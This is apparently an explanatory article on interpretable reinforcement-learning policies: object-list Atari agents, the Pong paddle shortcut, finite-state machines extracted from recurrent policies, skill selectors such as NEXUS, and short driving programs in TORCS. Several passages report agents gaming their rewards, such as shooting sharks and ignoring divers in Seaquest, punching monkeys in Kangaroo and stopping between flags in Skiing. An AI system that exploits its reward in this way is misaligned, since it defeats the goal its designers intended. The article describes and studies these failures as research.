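| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | -23,004 | -23,004 | -6,530 | -4,336 |
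| Tennis | -0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | -8.3 |

The SCoBots paper concludes that SCoBots do at least as well as deep networks in every game. This is roughly true of the unguided agents, but the guided agent did clearly worse than the deep network in Boxing.

The guided scores in Kangaroo and Skiing are weak evidence about features, because those agents received extra rewards that the networks did not. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points. The guided agent was also rewarded for progress towards the joey, and it completed the level. In Skiing, the designers first rewarded the agent based on its distances from the next two flags. It learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed. Without extra rewards, the object-based SCoBot got the same score as the network in Skiing, and both did worse than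 random play, which scores -17,098.

The deep networks were also a weak baseline. The games repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. On an older version without these repeats, and with somewhat different training settings, the same kind of network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, kept the repeated actions but trained a deep PPO agent for 200 million frames, which scored 13,525 and 8,588. So objects probably help an agent learn from limited play, but the SCoBot scores in these two games are well below what a deep network achieves with more training.

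### Objects read from the emulator's memory

The object lists behind the SCoBot scores came from OCAtari, a software package built around the emulator that runs the games. None of the scores depended on recognising anything in an image. OCAtari can make the lists in two ways.

One way to find objects is to search the image for each object's known colours in the places where that object can appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the scores are the same colour, so the software uses position to tell them apart. Talvitie and Bowling's agent may have confused the two.

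The other way to find the objects is to read the console's memory, which holds only 128 bytes. To learn what each byte encodes, Delfosse and colleagues had people and programs play the games while the image method tracked the objects. They looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position, and also altered bytes to see what moved on the screen. Reading memory is about 50 times faster than searching the image, which matters when training takes millions of frames.

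It also gives the agent more than a camera could. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, and objects in other games pass behind one another, but they stay on the list. Detectors that learn to find objects in images do much worse. Over seven games, the memory method had an average F1 score of 93.9, against 77.3 and 31.5 for two learned detectors, SPOC and SPACE. (F1 falls both when a detector misses objects and when it reports objects that are not there. A perfect score is 100.)

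To imitate a weaker detector, the SCoBots team dropped 5% of detections and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents with a neural action selector still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo, which is encouraging because the ball in Pong is only 2 pixels wide. But random errors tend to cancel out from frame to frame, whereas a real detector may miss the same object in the same place every time. The test also didn't include the decision trees. Delfosse and colleagues note that replacing OCAtari with a learned detector after training lowers performance, so their results show what a policy can do when object detection is nearly perfect.

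### Logic rules and editable programs

Other methods build different kinds of policy from the same lists. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) mentions NUDGE, which learns rules in first-order logic, and BlendRL, which combines such rules with a neural network.

A logic rule can contain a variable, as in "move away if any enemy is close", so the same rule covers one enemy or ten. A decision tree has to name each one, such as "shark 0" and "shark 1". According to Blüml and colleagues, such logic rules have transferred to games with different types and numbers of objects. Kohler and colleagues object that NUDGE, which learns logic rules, had been shown to work only on toy problems made for the purpose. BlendRL is meant for games in which some of the necessary concepts are missing. Its neural network can make up for the missing concepts, but nobody can read that part of the policy.

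The Pong program above came from INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues. It computes the difference between every pair of coordinates in the object list, uses DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of it to fit a tree with a limited number of leaves to a trained network, and prints the tree as Python code. In the Atari games, no tree came close to its teacher without the differences, but with them programs of 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers in six of eight games. The VIPER weighting did not change the size of the trees in Atari Pong, although Bastani and colleagues had found that it did in their own version of the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the difference tests may be one reason for the discrepancy.

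People can also edit the code. According to its manual, Seaquest players should rescue divers, but the points come from shooting enemies, so the trained agents seldom brought a diver to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one instruction at the top of the program that makes the submarine go up when a diver's horizontal position is above zero. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of games, up from 18.6%.

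Taking every difference produces many that mean nothing. One test in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. Another program, which reproduces an expert's rule for fertilising maize, subtracts days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. A crop specialist agreed that nitrogen and plant age were the right things to consider, but the difference between them is still meaningless. The distance functions in SCoBots avoid this problem because a person decided in advance which quantities to subtract.

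### The shortcut in Pong

In one frame of Pong, the path through an unguided SCoBot's tree depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. This seemed strange, so Delfosse and colleagues looked at how the opponent moves and found that its paddle follows the ball with a short delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and measured a correlation of 0.996.

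The ball's height and the opponent's height have a correlation of 0.996, so an agent can play well without watching the ball. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels between 34 and 190, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. The best linear guess from the opponent's height is then typically off by 45 × √(1 − 0.996²), or about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is about 15 pixels tall, so a paddle centred on the guess would usually hit the ball. The two features are therefore almost interchangeable during training, much like neighbouring pixels in a linear model, although here a reader can tell them apart by name.

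Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents relied more on the opponent than on the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation is plausible for agents that take the screen image as input, but less so for SCoBots, whose object lists came from the game's memory.

They then tested the agents in a version of Pong where the opponent plays normally but is invisible. Both the SCoBots and the deep networks dropped to about the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this weakness, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player.

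To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the object list and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. The second result was almost guaranteed, because the agent's inputs are the same whether or not the opponent is visible. Deleting a feature is attractive because the agent cannot go back to using it.

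The deletion also removes legitimate information, such as where the opponent has left a gap. This did not measurably reduce performance in Pong, where steep shots beat the opponent anyway, but it could against a better opponent.

Kohler and colleagues corrected their Pong program without retraining. Only one of its six tests involves the opponent, and in that test they replaced the opponent's height with the ball's. The edited program did as well as before in ordinary Pong and no longer lost performance against an altered opponent. Its teacher may have relied less on the shortcut to begin with, since the program's most important feature was the distance between paddle and ball.

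### Altered and simplified games

The altered opponent comes from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a collection of Atari games modified by overwriting the console's memory while a game runs. In "lazy enemy" Pong, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits the ball back. Meeting the ball is no harder for the agent, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is going.

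A deep PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in that game and -12.6 against the lazy enemy, where random play scores -20.1. An agent trained against the lazy enemy from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game is not too difficult. The few people who tried both versions lost by similar margins, averaging -13.7 in ordinary Pong and -12.2 against the lazy enemy.

Blüml and colleagues repeated the test with six algorithms, all of which learn from images:

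| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | -15 |
| C51 | 5 | -13 |
| PPO | 18 | -15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | -18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | -16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA, which has a more elaborate network, lost little performance, so an agent can avoid this shortcut without object inputs. IMPALA was far from the best player of ordinary Pong. Blüml and colleagues think its training method may explain the result, but they did not test this.

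They also ran a larger comparison on 15 games with one alteration each. About 130 people learned an original game and then played both versions. On average, people did better on the altered version of 13 games, slightly worse on one, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The deep agents did much worse on most of the altered games, and even IMPALA lost more than half its score in ten of the 15.

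Not every such loss is evidence of a shortcut. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed from Kangaroo, the score of Blüml and colleagues' PPO agent fell from 13,525 to 0. But in the earlier HackAtari experiments, a PPO agent trained on the version without dangers also scored 0. With nothing to punch, the agent earns hardly any points until it has climbed a long way, and it never learns that climbing earns points. People found the same version much easier.

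When games were altered, object-based agents lost less performance than deep networks, but their losses were still substantial. In a comparison of 17 games, SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. They lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games from the human study. Changes of colour hardly affected object-based agents, while recolouring the player in Boxing cut the deep PPO agent's score from 99 to -1. But when the alteration changed how the game worked, most of the object-based agents did badly too.

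These results fit what happened in Pong. Object inputs rule out shortcuts that depend on information missing from the list, so a policy that receives no colours cannot depend on them. But training can still produce a policy that exploits anything on the list, and the opponent's height is probably easier to exploit as a clean number than as a patch of pixels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) similarly warns that extracting too much information about objects raises the risk of shortcuts, while extracting too little can leave out what the task needs.

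Describing a policy in terms of objects reliably gives readers a chance to notice that it depends on something it shouldn't, but some readers will miss it. The distance between the two paddles is a plausible thing for a Pong player to consider, and it looks wrong only to someone who wonders why the ball is missing. Testing the policy on altered games is a useful second check because it can reveal a dependence that nobody suspected.

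The newest of these test collections, Delfosse and colleagues' JAXtari from October 2026, rebuilds more than 45 Atari games from scratch. It takes its object lists directly from the game's variables, and it lets researchers change things that they could not change by editing memory, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the original games still performed worse under most of the changes, including simplifications. The developers add that some changes alter which policy is best, so a lower score after such a change may not be due to a fault in the agent.

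### Crowded screens, mazes and missing properties

Object lists are easiest to read when they are short. Five objects form 10 pairs, but 30 form 435, and each pair can have several relations. In Seaquest, INTERPRETER started with 172 coordinates, which give 14,706 pairwise differences, and the tree-fitting ran out of memory. Kohler and colleagues then removed the coordinates that never change, leaving 54 coordinates and 1,431 differences, which the method could handle.

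SCoBots slow down for a related reason. In Seaquest, the unguided version took 25 hours to train, compared with about 11 for the deep network and 9 for the pruned version. Keeping only the closest few objects limits the growth, but "the closest enemy" may then refer to different enemies from one moment to the next, so its position can jump even when nothing has moved.

Mazes and terrain are a more basic problem. Delfosse and colleagues define objects as small things the player can interact with, which makes the walls of Ms. Pac-Man part of the background. This does no harm in Pong, where the walls never move and an agent can learn their positions. In a maze, though, a ghost 10 pixels away may be right behind the player or on the far side of a wall, with a long route between them. The distance feature has the same value in both cases, so no tree can use it to distinguish them. The SCoBots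 team suggests adding a route-finding algorithm, whose output could serve as a feature for the distance along the route.

Removing unchanging coordinates can hide terrain in a similar way. The ladders in the original Kangaroo never move, so INTERPRETER drops their positions, and the tree's thresholds encode them instead. A test on the player's horizontal position may actually check whether the player has reached a ladder, but the printed program doesn't mention ladders. If the ladders moved, the program would keep using their old positions.

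A list can also include the right objects but omit a property that matters. Two skiers in the same position need different actions if one faces left and the other right, so OCAtari adds orientation to the player's entry in Skiing. Colour is useless in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes the ghosts the player can eat from the dangerous ones. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Kohler and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn to act on the oxygen level if the list omits the oxygen bar.

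## Motion, memory and skills

An object list can also leave out velocity, which no single frame contains. Suppose the ball in Pong is level with the agent's paddle, 40 pixels away and approaching at 2 pixels per frame, so it will arrive in 20 frames. It will arrive 20 pixels higher if it is also rising by 1 pixel per frame, and 20 pixels lower if it is falling at that rate. The paddle is only about 15 pixels tall, so it has to move up in the first case and down in the second. The frame is the same in both cases, so a policy that receives only that frame has to treat them alike.

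In many Atari games, a single frame doesn't show everything the player needs to know, as Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. They checked 49 games and found none that required more than the last four frames. An agent can therefore use several frames at once, a velocity feature, or a memory that it updates as it plays. All three can support the same behaviour, but they look very different to a reader.

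### Past positions, velocities and memory

In the MountainCar rule that Kohler and colleagues print, velocity is an input. Its weight in the score for "push left" is −30.830, so moving right counts heavily against that action. Now suppose the policy receives the car's current and previous positions instead. The velocity is the difference between the two, and substituting it gives:

- push left: −29.861 × position + 30.830 × previous position + 0.575
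- push right: 7.474 × position − 8.237 × previous position + 0.054

The car behaves exactly as before, but the weights are now misleading. Someone who looks at the weight −29.861 would conclude that being further right counts strongly against pushing left, whereas in the original formula it counts slightly in favour (0.969). The new weights can only be interpreted together, much like those of neighbouring pixels.

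Past positions cause similar trouble in programs. One test in Kohler and colleagues' Seaquest program subtracts the shark's previous horizontal position from the submarine's previous one. The result is the distance between them one frame earlier, though it looks like a measure of motion. Another test subtracts the shark's current position from the submarine's previous one, which mixes distance with movement. SCoBots avoid this problem because velocity is one of their ready-made features.

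Velocities can also make learning easier. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow*, trained neural network policies on five simulated robot tasks. Policies that received only the current joint positions often failed. Adding the three differences between four successive positions brought most of them close to the performance of policies that received the true velocities. Two other versions received the same four positions without the subtraction, either all together or one at a time through a network with memory, and both did clearly worse on most tasks. The four positions contain the same information as one position and three differences, so the gap must come from how easily the network could use it. The comparison used three training runs per method and measured performance rather than readability.

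For agents that work from images, Shang and colleagues subtract the embeddings of successive frames, which takes less computation than finding the optical flow (the motion of every pixel) at each step. This often helped the agent, but it doesn't help a reader, since the numbers in the embeddings are unnamed and so are their differences.

A *recurrent* network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each observation. Hausknecht and Stone gave such a network one Pong frame at a time and blanked out each frame with probability one half. A velocity feature computed from the last two frames would often have been missing, but the recurrent network played well. To study its memory, they looked for the image sequences that most strongly activated individual memory units. One unit responded when the agent missed the ball, another when the ball bounced off a paddle,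 and a third when it bounced off a wall. People can recognise the events that activated these three sample units, but the other units may not have a meaning people can state.

On nine ordinary Atari games, the recurrent network did about as well overall as one that received four frames. It scored much higher on Frostbite (2,875 points against 519) and much lower on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). Memory is therefore most useful when frames are missing or when the relevant event happened long ago, but it makes the policy harder to read because it adds inputs that have no names.

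### Noise in a measured velocity

A velocity feature is only as good as the positions behind it. Suppose each measured position has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, independent from frame to frame. Subtracting one position from another combines two such errors:

√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 pixels per frame.

For a ball moving at 2 pixels per frame, that error is about a third of its speed. Measuring the movement across four frames and dividing by four cuts the error to about 0.18 pixels per frame.

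The difference matters when a policy has to predict where the ball will go. In the opening example, the ball is 20 frames away, so an error of 0.71 in its vertical velocity puts the prediction off by about 14 pixels, nearly the height of the paddle. An error of 0.18 puts it off by about 3.5 pixels.

But a velocity averaged over more frames takes longer to reflect a change. If the ball bounces and its vertical velocity changes from 2 to −2, the four-frame average is 1 after one frame, 0 after two, −1 after three and −2 after four.

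Some yes/no concepts tolerate noise better than others. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the one-frame measurement gets the direction of a ball moving at 2 pixels per frame wrong about once in 430 frames. Using the same measurement to test whether that ball is faster than 1.5 pixels per frame gives a wrong answer about 24% of the time. Velocity concepts were also the weak point in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its networks for predicting concepts from images reached 85% accuracy in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and at least 95% in every other task.

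The 3-pixel errors in Delfosse and colleagues' noise test would cause an error of about 4.2 pixels per frame in a velocity calculated from two consecutive frames. The games in which SCoBots coped with this noise therefore probably don't require accurate speeds.

### Turning a network's memory into a diagram

To add a velocity feature, a designer has to know what the policy must remember. The alternative is to train a recurrent network and try to read its memory afterwards. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) does this by turning the network into a *finite-state machine*, which has a limited number of memory states, each with an action attached, and a table that gives the next state for each kind of observation. One can draw the machine as circles joined by arrows.

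Koul and colleagues first train two small networks, one to compress the memory and one to compress what the recurrent network extracts from the image. The codes consist only of −1, 0 and 1, so they can repeat exactly, which long decimal numbers almost never do. They then insert the two networks into the policy, let it play, and record every code that occurs. Each distinct memory code becomes a state, and each distinct image code becomes a kind of observation. A standard algorithm then merges states that lead to the same behaviour. For Pong, this reduced 373 states and 372 kinds of observation to 3 and 10, and the resulting machine still won 21 to 0.

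In the Pong machine, the observation alone determined the next action, so the policy needed no memory. This is surprising because the network received one frame at a time, and a single frame does not show where the ball is heading. The policy probably managed without memory because these versions of the games had no randomness. If the agent and its opponent always play the same way, the ball always follows the same path, and a single frame is enough to identify the moment in the game. In Bowling and Freeway, the machines had only one kind of observation, so they ignored the screen. The Freeway policy moved up at every step.

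Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the smallest finite-state machines hard to interpret. The merging algorithm preserves behaviour but ignores meaning, so very different Pong scenes led into the same state. They therefore kept the large machine and simplified its diagram, replacing each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow. The remaining states are *decision points*, where the next state depends on the observation.

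They then tested whether each branch mattered. Starting with the least used branch at a decision point, they removed it, sent the policy down the most common branch instead, and checked the score. If the score held up, the branch stayed out. Some of their results, all for the smaller of two code sizes, are as follows:

| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
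|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | -77.1 | -80.7 |
| LunarLander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |

The CartPole machine mostly alternates between a state that pushes the cart left and one that pushes it right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold, and the switch back depends on both the pole's velocity and its angle. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, the machine applies torque in one direction until the lower part stops rising, then reverses it to build momentum. Both descriptions make physical sense, and they were possible partly because the inputs were named angles and velocities that Danesh and colleagues could plot at each decision point. Named inputs were not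 enough to make the LunarLander machine readable, since it still had 1,387 states after pruning.

### Atari policies that did not need the screen

All seven Atari policies ended up with no decision points and no loss in score, so each could be replaced by a fixed sequence of joystick moves. The same happened with policies trained by a stronger algorithm, R2D2, including one that scored 381,000 in Seaquest.

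One version of the Pong policy had a single decision point, which it reached once per round. There it chose between two routines, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds, because the game starts the ball in a very slightly different place in each. A heatmap of the pixels that determined the choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, as one would also expect from a player who follows the ball. Either routine won the point, so Danesh and colleagues could delete the choice. They compare it to a driver picking one of two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

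The pruned Pong machine showed that good play in this version of the game required neither velocity nor position. Someone who expected the policy to use the ball's velocity could easily have spent a long time looking for it in the network. Even a disappointing compact description can therefore be useful, because it can reveal that a policy never needed the features its designers had in mind. But the description does not explain why the moves work. The machine is a fixed routine with 271 states and reads like a list of button presses.

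Most of the original networks did react to the screen, but in ways that made no difference to the score. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* cautions that an agent may act like the extracted machine without working that way internally. The lack of randomness also matters, because every game without randomness has some fixed sequence of actions that wins. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, different episodes produced largely separate sets of states, and the machines were hard to analyse. It is unclear whether the method failed there or the networks had memorised many separate sequences.

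*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also extracts small finite-state machines from recurrent policies, but so that verification software can analyse them. The states therefore do not need to mean anything to a person.

### Choosing skills instead of joystick moves

Kohler and colleagues' Seaquest program chooses a move such as "down, right and fire" in every frame. A person explaining the game would use larger units, such as fighting the sharks, fetching a diver or going up for air. Each of these could be a *skill*, a policy with its own goal that controls the agent for many frames. Unlike objects and relations, which simplify a policy's inputs, skills simplify its choices.

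*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEXUS, a system that combines the two. A selector uses a list of objects to choose a skill, which is a small neural network that chooses the joystick move. In Seaquest, the skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. In Kangaroo, they are navigating, handling enemies and collecting fruit. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, they are gathering resources, making tools, meeting bodily needs, fighting and exploring.

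Each skill has its own reward, and all the skills learn from everything the agent does. If the submarine happens to pick up a diver while it is fighting, the rescue skill learns from that too.

Emunds and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to generate skills and rewards for the two Atari games from the game manuals, then changed much of its code. For fighting in Seaquest, GPT-4o's version rewarded the agent whenever the number of enemies fell, so the agent could presumably get the reward by waiting for a shark to leave the screen. The final version gives 1 point when the score rises and subtracts 1 when the agent loses a life. The researchers wrote all the rewards for Crafter by hand.

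Emunds and colleagues compare three kinds of selector. The first is a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each skill and picks the highest, which leaves the reason for the choice hidden. The second is a fixed set of rules, which for Seaquest amounts to:

```
if oxygen is low or all divers are aboard: surface
else if an enemy is close: fight
else if a diver is available: rescue
else: fight
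```

The third kind combines rules that decide which skills are allowed with a network that chooses among them. In Seaquest, fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed when a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed when oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard. A reader can tell from the rules when the submarine may surface, but not whether it will. It surfaced in about 70% of the steps where the rules allowed it. Replacing the network with a random choice among the allowed skills clearly lowered the scores, so the network was important to performance, even though nobody can read how it chooses.

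NEXUS chooses a skill at every step, without waiting for the previous one to finish. With the fixed rules, for example, it can switch away from surfacing as soon as oxygen is no longer low. A skill may still last for many frames, but only because the conditions that selected it still hold.

### What NEXUS achieved

The main comparison is with PPO and PQN, a fast relative of DQN. Both received the same object lists as NEXUS. The table shows averages, which for these three methods are over six training runs. "Progress" is how far the agent got through a Kangaroo level. The altered games have no enemies or other threats.

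| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Score, altered Seaquest | Kangaroo score | Progress | Progress, altered Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 550 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 950 | 47.3% | 40.5% |
| NEXUS, network | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 1,889 | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| NEXUS, rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 83.8% | 52.0% |
| NEXUS, mixture | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 909 | 85.6% | 72.1% |
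| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 1,522 | 110.0% | 101.7% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 1,956 | 101.7% | 118.3% |

NEXUS learned most of the intended skills in Seaquest and Kangaroo, while PQN and PPO mostly learned to shoot in Seaquest and to deal with threats in Kangaroo. In Crafter, NEXUS learned all five skills and PQN learned only some. This difference is partly by design, since each NEXUS skill trained on its own reward and PQN and PPO never received those rewards. Emunds and colleagues therefore also gave PQN the skill rewards, combined in three ways. PQN then learned individual skills but failed to coordinate them and scored far below NEXUS, which suggests that a separate network for each skill helps.

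Shooting sharks while ignoring the divers is an example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. With the fixed rules, NEXUS collected about two and a half times as many divers as PQN and also scored more points. In Kangaroo, the selectors with rules got furthest through the level, although the network selector scored more. That difference is uncertain, because the network selector's standard deviation was 1,771 points, almost as large as its average. People and a language model had built the manual's goals into NEXUS's skills, so it is not surprising that NEXUS pursued them. The extra rewards for guided SCoBots had a similar effect in Kangaroo.

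Removing the enemies from Seaquest reduced the scores of PQN, PPO and the network selector to 0. With the fixed rules, NEXUS scored more than four times as much as in the ordinary game and collected 41 divers. Emunds and colleagues credit the rules, which switch off skills that aren't needed. In Kangaroo, a network selector lost more than a third of its progress when the threats were removed, while the mixture held up better. In Crafter, all three versions did as well as before or better when the agent no longer needed to drink.

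BlendRL did better than NEXUS on most of these measures, and NUDGE got further in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute their results on the altered games to detailed rules that people wrote for each game, such as when to fire at an enemy at the same depth. NEXUS needs less of this work, but people still had to edit the code that the language model wrote.

All of these scores assume accurate object lists. In one test, Emunds and colleagues hid 10% of the objects and added position errors of 3 pixels. The agent received each hidden object's last known position, so a moving shark would appear to stop and then jump. Agents trained without this noise did much worse in Seaquest when it was added, but NEXUS agents trained with it lost little performance.

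Skills are not useful in every game. In Pong, Breakout and Freeway, NEXUS did about as well as the ordinary agents. Two of the Freeway skills, moving up and avoiding a crash, are nearly the same as the joystick moves "forward" and "wait", so choosing a skill is no simpler than choosing a move.

### The skills themselves remain unreadable

NEXUS's rule-based selector for Seaquest has 4 conditions, and NUDGE's policy has 46. To follow a decision, a reader has to check an average of 3 conditions in NEXUS and 23.56 in NUDGE, taken over the possible outcomes. But NUDGE's rules choose individual movements, such as turning left to aim, while the NEXUS count covers only the choice of a skill such as "fight". Neural networks with three layers of 64 units each then produce the movements. In Wabartha and Pineau's HyperCombinator, by contrast, the rule that produces the movement is readable, but the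 choice of rule is not.

If the submarine runs into a shark, the rules and the reward don't explain why the fighting skill steered it there. The rules show only that this skill was in control because an enemy was within 40 pixels, and the reward shows only that the skill lost a point when the submarine lost a life.

A reader can still use the rewards to anticipate problems. Only the fighting skill has an explicit penalty for losing a life, so the rescue skill might take more risks near enemies. Checking this would require watching the skill play, as with any other neural network.

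## Road geometry and vehicle state in driving

A road fits as badly into a list of objects as the walls of a maze do. A kerb or a painted line has no single position or size. A designer could cut it into short pieces and list their coordinates, but the list would change with the choice of cuts, and no single piece would show whether the car is about to leave the road. What matters is where the car is relative to the boundary, and a few numbers describe that:

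- The *lateral offset* is the car's distance from the centre of its lane, measured at right angles to the road.
- The *heading error* is the angle between the direction in which the car points and the direction of the road.
- The *curvature* is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. A bend with a radius of 50 m has a curvature of 0.02 per metre, and a straight road has a curvature of 0.
- The *gap* is the distance to the car ahead, and the *closing speed* is the rate at which the gap shrinks.

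### A steering rule and its pixel version

A simple steering rule needs only the first three:

steering angle = wheelbase × curvature − 0.1 × offset − heading error

Angles are in radians, and left is positive. The wheelbase is the distance between the front and rear axles. The first term is roughly the angle that keeps a centred car on the bend, the second steers an off-centre car back towards the centre, and the third turns the car parallel to the road.

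Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m is on a left bend with a radius of 50 m. It points along the road but is 0.5 m left of the centre. The bend has a curvature of 0.02 per metre, which adds 2.7 × 0.02 = 0.054 radians, or about 3.1 degrees, of steering to the left. The offset adds 0.1 radians per metre, so 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 radians, or about 2.9 degrees, to the right. The heading error is zero and adds nothing, so the car steers about 0.2 degrees to the left. Because the car goes nearly straight while the road curves left, it moves closer to the centre.

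A reader can also work out what each term does by removing it. Without the heading term, the car would reach the centre while still pointing to the right of the road, overshoot, and swerve from side to side. For small angles, each full swerve would cover 2π × √(2.7 / 0.1), or about 33 m, at any speed. With the heading term, the car settles in the centre with almost no overshoot.

Suppose the rule instead takes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which gives it 12,288 weights for the steering angle. With suitable weights it might also output 0.2 degrees, but a centred car on a straight road would get nearly the same angle. The formula shows how the two cases differ, since one is 3.1 − 2.9 and the other is 0 − 0. The image weights would not show this, because the offset, the heading error and the bend all move the same painted lines, so the weight of a pixel on a line mixes all three.

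The gap to the car ahead and the speed at which it closes both matter for braking. If the gap is 20 m and shrinks by 5 m every second, a collision is 4 seconds away. A rule such as "brake if a collision is less than 4 seconds away" combines both numbers, so time to collision is worth giving to a decision tree as a feature, like the distance from ball to paddle in Pong.

### Short driving programs in TORCS

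Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs to control steering and acceleration in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The programs could use 29 sensor readings. Each program had to consist of PID controllers, which use a standard formula from control engineering, with optional if-statements to switch between them. The search had to find only the numbers and the conditions for switching.

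The method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), starts by training a neural network to drive. It then tries short programs and adjusts their constants until their outputs are close to the network's. The best program then drives a lap, and NDPS adds the network's outputs for the situations along the way to its examples, as in DAgger. The search continues among similar programs with the larger set of examples. Without the added examples, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a lap.

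The steering program for Aalborg, the harder of two training tracks, uses a single sensor, the car's offset from the middle of the track:

steering = −0.97 × offset − 0.05 × (sum of the last five offsets) + 49.98 × (previous offset − current offset)

The offset is 0 in the middle of the track, 1 at the left edge and −1 at the right edge. If the car stays at 0.2, the program steers right by 0.97 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.244, about a quarter of the full range. If the car is returning to the middle by 0.005 per step, the last term adds 0.25 to the left, and the car steers almost straight. This term replaces the heading error, because a car that points away from the road's direction changes its offset as it moves.

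The program has no input for road curvature. On a long left bend the car has to keep steering left, but once its offset is steady, the program steers left only if the car is to the right of the middle. The steering then equals −(0.97 + 5 × 0.05) × offset, or −1.22 × offset, so on a bend that needs a tenth of the full steering range, the car stays about 8% of the way from the middle to the outside edge. The program also has no input for other cars, so it would drive into one that had stopped in its path.

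The acceleration program is cautious. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the car is within 0.001 of the middle, and 0.40 otherwise. Since the car is rarely so well centred, the program mostly aims for the same engine speed on straights and in bends. That probably explains much of its slowness compared with the network:

| Track | Used in training? | Neural network, lap time | NDPS program, lap time |
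|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | Yes | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| Aalborg | Yes | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| CG Track 2 | No | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| E-Road | No | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Alpine 2 | No | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Ruudskogen | No | Crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The program took 13% longer per lap than the network on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% longer on Aalborg, but it finished on all four new tracks and the network finished on none. It also steered more smoothly, with a steering standard deviation of 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1 and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. When Verma and colleagues blocked the offset and engine-speed sensors half the time, the program drove 1,477 m on Aalborg before crashing and the network drove 71 m.

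A rule based on offset should transfer well, since an offset of 0.2 means the same thing on every track. But a slower car is also easier to keep on the road, and the network had 27 more inputs that could cause errors on a new track. Verma and colleagues credit the restricted form of the programs. They did not test a network with only the program's two sensors, or one driving at the program's speed, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

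Because the formula was short, an automatic solver could also prove properties of the car's behaviour. For one steering program, it showed that if the offset changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the steering changes by less than 0.11 from one step to the next. All of this work relied on accurate sensor readings, and Verma and colleagues left images to future work.

### Trees with small formulas in their leaves

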